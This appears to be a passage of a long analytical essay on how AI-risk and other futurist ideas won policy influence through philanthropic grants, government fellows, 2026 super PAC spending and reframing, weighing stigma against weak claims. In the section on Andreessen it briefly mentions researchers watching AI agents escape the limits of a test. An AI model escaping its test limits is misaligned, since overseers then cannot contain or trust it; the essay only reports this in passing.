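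Nitarshan Rajkumar, an AI researcher from Cambridge, helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute while advising the science secretary. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had helped start the Centre for the Governance of AI inside Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and then worked at OpenAI. They brought AI safety from universities and companies into a new office, so they didn't first have to persuade an existing agency to make room for it.

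Access through a minister lasts only as long as the minister's interest does. Sunak lost office in July 2024, but by then the AI Safety Institute had permanent staff and a budget, and the next government kept it.

### Grants

The main grants to the two think tanks were:

| Donor | Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | CSET | January 2019 | $55 million |
| Hewlett Foundation | CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity | November 2019 | $2 million |
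| Open Philanthropy | CSET | January 2021 | $8 million |
| Open Philanthropy | CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND, in six gifts | 2023 to 2025 | About $32 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | 2025 | $1 million |

The largest gift to RAND was $10.5 million in October 2023 (Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). A further $6 million went to the same RAND centre that Tallinn supported. The last of the six gifts was $2.5 million in May 2025, part of it for a new centre on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. CSET reported its August 2021 grant as $42 million, about $3 million more than Open Philanthropy's figure. By either count, Open Philanthropy had given CSET over $100 million in under three years. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown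 University* grant was much smaller.

Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had helped set up research centres on existential risk, gave his $1 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. Peter Thiel funded the futurists themselves. He gave to the Singularity Institute and in 2006 pledged up to $3.5 million to de Grey's Methuselah Foundation, most of it on condition that other people gave too. Thiel's link to the government was a former employee, Jim O'Neill, who became deputy health secretary.

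Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving (2025) that November, after making all of these grants.

Grant records are good evidence of who paid whom, when, and for what stated purpose, but much weaker evidence of influence, because donors choose people who already have some. Open Philanthropy backed Matheny partly because officials trusted him, so he might have reached the White House without its money. The grants may have mattered more for the people around him. CSET's founding team included a former CIA analyst, a former federal judge, and Helen Toner, who came from Open Philanthropy. Another founding fellow, Ben Buchanan, later advised the Biden White House on AI. Measuring the effect of the grants would require comparing people like these with equally qualified people whom no foundation supported.

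### The dispute over fellows

Open Philanthropy was also funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023 (Bordelon, 2023). Fortune's newsletter described this as influence that the foundation was "covertly wielding" (Lazzaro, 2023).

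The nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service ran a fellowship that trained people with expertise in AI or biotechnology and helped them find placements of one or two years, to give policymakers staff who understood new technology (The Chronicle of Philanthropy). The institute started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked at CSET.

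The critics Bordelon quoted said the fellows pushed the risk of an AI catastrophe up the agenda and crowded out other worries. They also warned of capture, meaning that policy would end up serving the companies it was supposed to control. Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that if the government required developers to get a licence, only a few large companies could comply, and their lead would become permanent. The New American, a right-wing magazine hostile to the whole network, repeated her argument.

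Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and that the foundation had no say in screening, training or placing fellows. He added that Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own legal entity, so the separation was recent. Horizon's defenders could point out that the arrangement was legal and had precedents. Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since 1973, and by the end of 2022 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was helping to pay for dozens of jobs in the Biden administration.

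Raji's economic argument is sound for a licence that costs a lot to obtain, but there is little sign that the fellows won one. Congress has passed no licensing law, and in 2019 Open Philanthropy was worried about regulating too soon. The fellows may still have affected which experts a senator's staff invited or which risks a memo put first. Drafts and calendars could show whether they did, but a list of salaries can't. Many other people, most of them with more money, also put pressure on congressional staff.

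Horizon's seed money alone was about eleven times the roughly $260,000 that OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying in 2023. Meta, which opposed strict rules for AI models, reported about $19 million that year. Meta's figure covers all its lobbying, from privacy to taxes, and the law doesn't require it to report how much went on AI. Fellows also work in the offices where staff write bills, which lobbyists can't do. The foundation's money therefore mattered more than the totals suggest, though it was still small beside a large company's.

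Complaints later came from the right as well. The Washington Examiner linked Horizon to effective altruism and to supporters of export controls on advanced chips. Some of those supporters wanted to stay ahead of China and did not necessarily share the foundation's fear of AI.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaign money soon far exceeded the grants. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy in 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

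The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, who had co-written the paper about the cleaning robot and now ran Anthropic, gave Public First $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit connected with the network, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

Published totals differ widely because they count different things:

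| Source | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors | Over $180 million |
| Stan | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Sledge | Spending by the two networks in primaries | $50.7 million |
| Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* | Direct spending on candidates by groups that promote AI, up to late October | Over $29 million |

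Anthropic's gifts and money from OpenAI's executives supported opposite sides on regulation. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, counts both in its total and treats the AI industry as one bloc that is buying the policies it prefers. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since rules it already meets might burden its competitors more, which is close to what Raji had feared.

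The networks clashed most directly in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores had co-written New York's law on frontier AI models. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

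By then voters had turned against data centres, and the industry's groups became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its biggest effort in a competitive race was for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting her, but she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also concludes that the industry's groups struggled to turn money into victories.

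In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans whom either network backed lost. Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, so the results are a poor test of what the money could do. The crypto industry's main super PAC claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A donor who backs likely winners may gain access to them afterwards without having changed who won. White argues that the crypto groups' power in Congress came largely from lawmakers' fear of them, which spending records don't show.

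Some of the records are also incomplete. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, and a watchdog group has complained that this breaks disclosure rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough to threaten a few members of Congress with expensive primaries before they vote on an AI law.

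## Did association with a subculture hold the ideas back, and did reframing help?

Donors and programme managers could get an idea into an agency, but they couldn't stop senators and rival scientists from ridiculing it. Darwin blamed the troubles of cryonics on cryobiologists who feared for their careers, and Drexler blamed officials who feared a backlash against nanotechnology. Both men had an interest in blaming other people's attitudes, because the alternative explanation was that their own claims were weak.

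Stigma means that people reject a proposal because of who supports it. If stigma held the ideas back, officials and scientists should have turned down sound work once they learned of its connection to the futurists, and the same claim should have done better coming from someone else. If the claims themselves were weak, their traction should have depended on the evidence, whoever presented it, and a new name should have helped only when the claim changed too.

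Poor fit with an agency's mission, or chance, could also explain why proposals gained or lost traction. If poor fit was the cause, one agency would have refused what another was buying, and even accurate, respectable work would have gone unused where nobody had the job of using it. If chance decided, traction should have risen and fallen with events that had little to do with the proposal, such as a quarrel over a different programme.

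| Idea | Original claim | New name | New institution | Dropped | Highest traction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space colonies | Thousands of people could soon live in orbit | Space industrialization; solar power satellites | NASA and the Energy Department | The colonists | Grant for the colonies; programme for the satellites |
| Idea futures | Public betting odds should guide opinion on disputed questions | Decision support; crowd forecasting | DARPA, then IARPA | Money and public entry | Programme |
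| Molecular manufacturing | Machines could build almost anything, molecule by molecule | Atomically precise manufacturing | DARPA and the Energy Department | Self-copying machines and the universal assembler | Grant; the word "nanotechnology" got a law |
| Cryonics | Future doctors could revive the frozen dead | Organ banking, which was partly a separate and older aim | National Science Foundation centre | The dead | None for cryonics; programme for organs |
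| Ending ageing | Repairs could let people live 1,000 years | Geroscience | National Institute on Aging, then ARPA-H | Indefinite life | Programme |
| AI risk | A machine smarter than people could end humanity | AI safety, then AI security | Oxford, then government testing institutes | Extinction, in most official texts | Standing offices and state laws |

In every row, the version that got furthest had dropped the proposal's most contested claim. Stigma and weak claims explain this equally well, because dropping such a claim makes a proposal both more respectable and more likely to be true. Cases in which only one of these changed are useful for telling the two explanations apart.

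### Where the explanations disagree

The clearest case of stigma is the Society for Cryobiology's refusal in 1985 to publish the cryonicists' dog research, which was ordinary cryobiology. But the Society was a scientific body, and cryonicists applied for public grants so rarely that nobody knows whether a government agency would have rejected their work too. Agencies later funded research on vitrified organs, even though cryonicists had paid for much of the groundwork. The connection with cryonics evidently mattered less after a rabbit had survived with a transplanted kidney that had been vitrified.

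One of the repairs on de Grey's list gained acceptance through evidence, without help from a better reputation. Gerontologists rejected the whole list in 2005, but killing worn-out cells became a respectable line of research once it had worked in mice.

Gleiberman recounts that de Grey had also tried reframing his project as a charity. De Grey reasoned that more than 100,000 people die every day of causes that almost never kill the young, so curing ageing would add more healthy years than feeding the hungry. This changed the project's stated purpose but not its claim, and it doesn't seem to have influenced any agency.

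Respectability wasn't enough to secure funding either. Barzilai's metformin trial was mainstream and modest, but no agency or company considered it their job to fund it. ARPA-H, which isn't tied to a particular disease, took up aging research and hired Hébert, whom immortalists admired. An official worried about stigma would probably not have chosen him. Solar power satellites lost their funding in 1980 even without the space colonists, after energy companies and fusion researchers had turned against them.

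The history of crowd forecasting also suggests that association with a subculture was not the main obstacle. The senators of 2003 never mentioned the Extropians, and the classified market that followed had nothing to do with gambling. Analysts still ignored it, mostly because they gained nothing by using it, according to the 25 interviews. Chance played a larger part in the 2003 cancellation than any link to a subculture, since the betting market belonged to an office that Congress was already trying to close.

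Stigma can't explain why US officials became more cautious about AI, because it was getting worse beforehand. In 2025, Trump's advisers were calling people who feared AI "doomers", but in June 2026 the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. A model that was very good at hacking can explain the change. At most, stigma may have led officials to focus on hacking rather than extinction. AI risk is also the only case in the table where part of the original claim came back. In November 2026, Burnham told Parliament that AI might soon improve itself, which is close to what Good wrote in 1965, and he didn't need a new name for the idea.

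### Muehlhauser's case studies

Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from the Singularity Institute to Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how donors can help a young field grow. For Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he collected candidates from the foundation's earlier research, an almanac of American philanthropy and colleagues' suggestions. He chose cases that had helpful sources and resembled AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016. He read or skimmed the histories, fairly thoroughly for bioethics and more quickly for the others, which included cryonics and molecular nanotechnology.

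Both of those fields had grown slowly, and Muehlhauser noticed that their advocates had written for the general public before doing much technical work. The publicity annoyed cryobiologists and chemists, some of whom wrongly suspected that it had brought in large sums of money. The advocates also spoke dismissively of these neighbouring sciences, the natural source of recruits and grants. The scientists responded with boundary work. The lesson for a new field is to do technical research before seeking publicity and to avoid disparaging neighbouring sciences.

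Muehlhauser was "very uncertain" that any of this had slowed the two fields, and acknowledged that doubts about feasibility might be the whole explanation. His account of the cryobiologists' conduct relied on a cryonicist's history, which he warned might be biased. He also dated the National Nanotechnology Initiative to 2003, the year of the law that left out the study of Drexler's proposal, but the programme had begun about three years earlier.

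AI risk is a hard test for his lesson. Yudkowsky wrote about superintelligence for years with little technical work to show, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out two years before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru recalls that many people in the field used to laugh at warnings like Elon Musk's. If early publicity and ridicule were enough to stunt a field, they should have stunted this one. But leading computer scientists joined it and AI kept improving, while nobody revived a cryonics patient or built a molecular assembler.

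Muehlhauser's bioethics case suggests that it also mattered whether a subject already had established experts. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. Twelve years later 84% of schools did, and outsiders, many of them theologians and philosophers, had become the experts. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser follows, points out that European doctors faced the same dilemmas over new technology. Their medical societies, however, had kept control of ethics, so bioethicists there stayed in a secondary role. American doctors had not taken charge of the subject, and donors needed only about $10 million to $20 million to help others do so. Cryonicists and Drexler ran into sciences that already had experts on freezing tissue and making molecules. Around 2000, hardly any computer scientists were working on how to control a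 machine smarter than themselves, so few people had a position to defend.

Money can sometimes repair a bad reputation. Muehlhauser summarises the political scientist Steven Teles's study of how conservative legal ideas recovered in liberal-dominated American law schools. In 1980 a report for one foundation told conservative donors that their movement had to improve its moral reputation. Many shifted their funding to groups such as the Federalist Society, whose debates and student chapters made the ideas less embarrassing to hold. This took decades and patient donors. Muehlhauser also thinks that neoliberalism, a related movement, succeeded largely because its policies suited big business, which limits what poorer movements can copy.

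### Does the messenger matter?

Historical cases rarely hold an argument constant while the person making it changes. An experiment can. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried something close to this with 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The experts rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read a short passage, and rated the statements again. Software assigned each person one of four passages at random:

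- an explanation of the danger by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook;
- Bill Joy's essay from 2000;
- a vivid near-term forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
- a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, which didn't mention extinction and served as the comparison.

Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect and no significant difference between the passages.

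The experiment can rule out only large effects. Eighty-seven people got past the reading, about 22 per passage. Their ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so two groups' final ratings would have to differ by roughly 0.7 points to be statistically significant by the usual test. Comparing people with their own earlier answers would detect somewhat smaller shifts. The passages also made different arguments, so even a clear difference in ratings wouldn't have shown that the author's reputation caused it.

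One participant objected to a reading that extrapolated from past progress, writing that it "smells strongly of the same bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used in his books". That is guilt by association with a futurist, but the participant also argued that matching the number of transistors to the number of neurons doesn't produce human intelligence. Even in a single answer, it is hard to tell how much of the objection is stigma and how much is a judgement about the claim.

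Field's results are more informative about wording. Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both. People who reject a bold claim will often accept a cautious one on the same subject, so reframing can win support without changing anyone's mind about the bold claim.

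Field thinks scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Omohundro's argument about why machines would seek resources is usually called "instrumental convergence", and only 21% of the experts knew that term well or fairly well. Those who knew it were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

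In March 2026, the audience at a Harvard event heard the argument from the original subculture. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book co-written by Nate Soares of MIRI, the former Singularity Institute. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after it. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk that AI would cause extinction or leave people powerless, and none lowered it, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it. The median estimate afterwards was 70%.

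MIRI's history evidently didn't put off these newcomers, though they may not have known about it. The experts may have resisted because of MIRI's reputation or because they had already heard the arguments. The study had no comparison group, its audience had chosen to attend, and one of the two researchers was promoting his own book, so its results are weak evidence of how the public or officials would react.

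Researchers could test for stigma directly by giving people the same argument under different labels. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, but its design would also suit this question. Participants answer a survey, read a packet of articles that either do or don't describe AI in human terms, and answer the survey again. Another group reads about severe risks from AI, which lets the researchers check whether a single sitting can shift opinions at all. A study of stigma could give congressional staff packets that are identical except for the label "transhumanist", "AI safety" or "AI security".

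### Should an idea's origins count against it?

Outside researchers have asked how much of the old community survives in the new field of AI safety. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a reading group on *Superintelligence*, chooses a career on the community's advice, and goes to work for an AI company while still reading its forums. People like this carry the community's ideas into industry, universities and policy organisations.

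Ahmed's team deliberately studied only this community, so their work can't show that it is more closed than other fields. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues more pointedly that researchers escaped the baggage of academia by building their own institutions but may have lost some of its strengths. The field's name also suggests a broader scope than many of its members have in mind. Most outsiders would take "AI safety" to mean preventing any harm from AI, but *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds that this definition conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field talk about their work.

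Gebru and Émile Torres are the sharpest critics of the field's origins. Gebru studies bias in algorithms, and Torres, a philosopher, was a longtermist for about a decade before turning against the movement. While writing a paper published in 2024, they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect AI to surpass people soon, cosmists want to spread through space and re-engineer it, and rationalists belong to the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Torres says the acronym began as shorthand, because someone like Bostrom had ties to so many of these movements that listing them became unmanageable.

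DAIR, Gebru's research institute, summarises their argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue that companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with very broad abilities, because of a vision that came from these movements, and that transhumanism grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their view, racist, sexist and ableist attitudes survive among the people building AGI and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups, and talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid responsibility. Torres's later summary, *TESCREAL*, presents the framework as a way to criticise the root causes of the AGI race instead of its effects on society.

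Part of this is well supported as an account of motives. Yudkowsky set out to build a superintelligent machine, and Bostrom defined existential risk partly in transhumanist terms. But the danger could still be real, and Torres thinks it is. According to Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research and expects continued technological development to end in a global catastrophe.

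Ozy Brennan, who defends effective altruists, objects that people often accept one of the seven ideas without the others. Someone can worry about advanced AI, for example, without wanting to live forever or settle space. Brennan also points out that Torres and Gebru put Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, in the same bundle as the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. The bundle is therefore a poor guide to whether AI is dangerous, because any doubt that transhumanist origins cast on the claim that AI could kill everyone applies equally to Andreessen's confidence that it won't.

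Andreessen attacks the worried side in similar terms. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his case, the fear of superintelligence is religious speculation that nobody can test. He also finds it contradictory to imagine a machine clever enough to destroy the world that still follows a foolish instruction blindly. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that great skill can serve any goal, is a reply to that second point. Andreessen's objection about testability was stronger when the worried side relied on thought experiments than it is now that researchers have watched AI agents escape the limits of a test.

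The worry about machines is also older than the movements that Gebru and Torres blame. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the critics' method to the critics themselves, tracing their language about millenarian cults to theological and political writing of the early and mid-twentieth century. Identifying a position's predecessors can't settle who is right, because every position has them.

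The origins of an idea matter more when readers have to take somebody's word for it. Anyone can check the steps of the argument about the off switch, so it makes no difference who thought of them. But outsiders can't check an estimate of a 70% chance of extinction, so they need to know how the person reached it. If ten forecasters learned to think about AI on the same forums, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers. The work of Gebru, Torres and Ahmed's team helps readers learn about this kind of shared background.

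Some of the same critics' objections don't depend on where the ideas came from. The TESCREAL paper argues in its abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, that engineers can't test a system for safety when nobody has defined what it is supposed to do. Government institutes partly avoid this problem by testing for particular abilities, such as hacking, but they can't certify a whole model as safe this way.

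Torres also worries about how officials might use longtermists' calculations. Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* repeats an example from Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar who is mostly sympathetic to longtermism. The CIA tells the president that a madman somewhere in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. If the future could hold 10^16 lives, the madman's expected toll is 10 billion, over a hundred times Germany's population, and a president who trusted the calculation might destroy the country. Brennan replies that longtermists treat such conclusions as paradoxes to solve and have seldom acted on them. That is somewhat reassuring about the present, but Häggström was concerned about politicians who might take the calculation literally.

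Many critics of AI risk have argued less carefully. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) separates attacks on character from substantive arguments. One writer it cites accused Bostrom of belonging to a new-age cult, partly because restrictions on AI would delay technological immortality, so the stigma sometimes came from people who shared the futurists' hopes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that critics made their case mostly in the popular media and that hardly any scholarly work had developed it rigorously, which means the field could gain ground without having answered the best objections.

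### The proposals nobody remembers

All of this evidence comes from ideas that became famous. Historians don't write about proposals that an agency rejected by letter and the author then abandoned. Muehlhauser's method adds to this bias because he preferred cases with good sources, and people usually write a field's history only after it has conspicuously succeeded or failed.

Gaps in the historical record can make reframing look effective when it does nothing. If advocates renamed half of 200 futurist proposals and five from each half won funding, the new names would have made no difference. Historians would find all ten successes. They would also find perhaps 20 of the failures under the original names, because some of these are colourful enough to become well known, as cryonics did. The renamed failures would look like any other rejected grant applications, so nobody would connect them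 with the futurists. In the resulting record, all five renamed proposals succeeded, compared with five of the 25 others, so renaming would appear to raise the success rate from 20% to 100%.

Officials often rename an idea after deciding to pay for it, which also makes it hard to tell whether reframing helped. In 2000 DARPA agreed to fund research on betting markets, and the following year it issued its call for "Electronic Market-Based Decision Support". The health department described Hébert's programme as help for stroke patients almost a year after ARPA-H had hired him. Britain's testing institute had existed for more than a year when ministers replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. The new wording may have protected these ideas from critics, but it can't have led to the original decisions.

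Researchers were using the term "AI safety" years before governments spent much on the field. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding for the field overtook philanthropic funding only around 2023, after ChatGPT. The delay suggests that the new name wasn't enough to win government funding, though it may have helped by giving officials a research community to call on once they were alarmed.

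Drexler's supporters adopted the term "atomically precise manufacturing" before the Energy Department took it up, so in this case the timing is consistent with the new name having helped. But they had also narrowed their claim, and a sympathetic engineer was working inside the department. Separating the effects of these three factors would require applications that changed only the name. Most of those would be among the proposals the National Science Foundation declined, which it doesn't publish.
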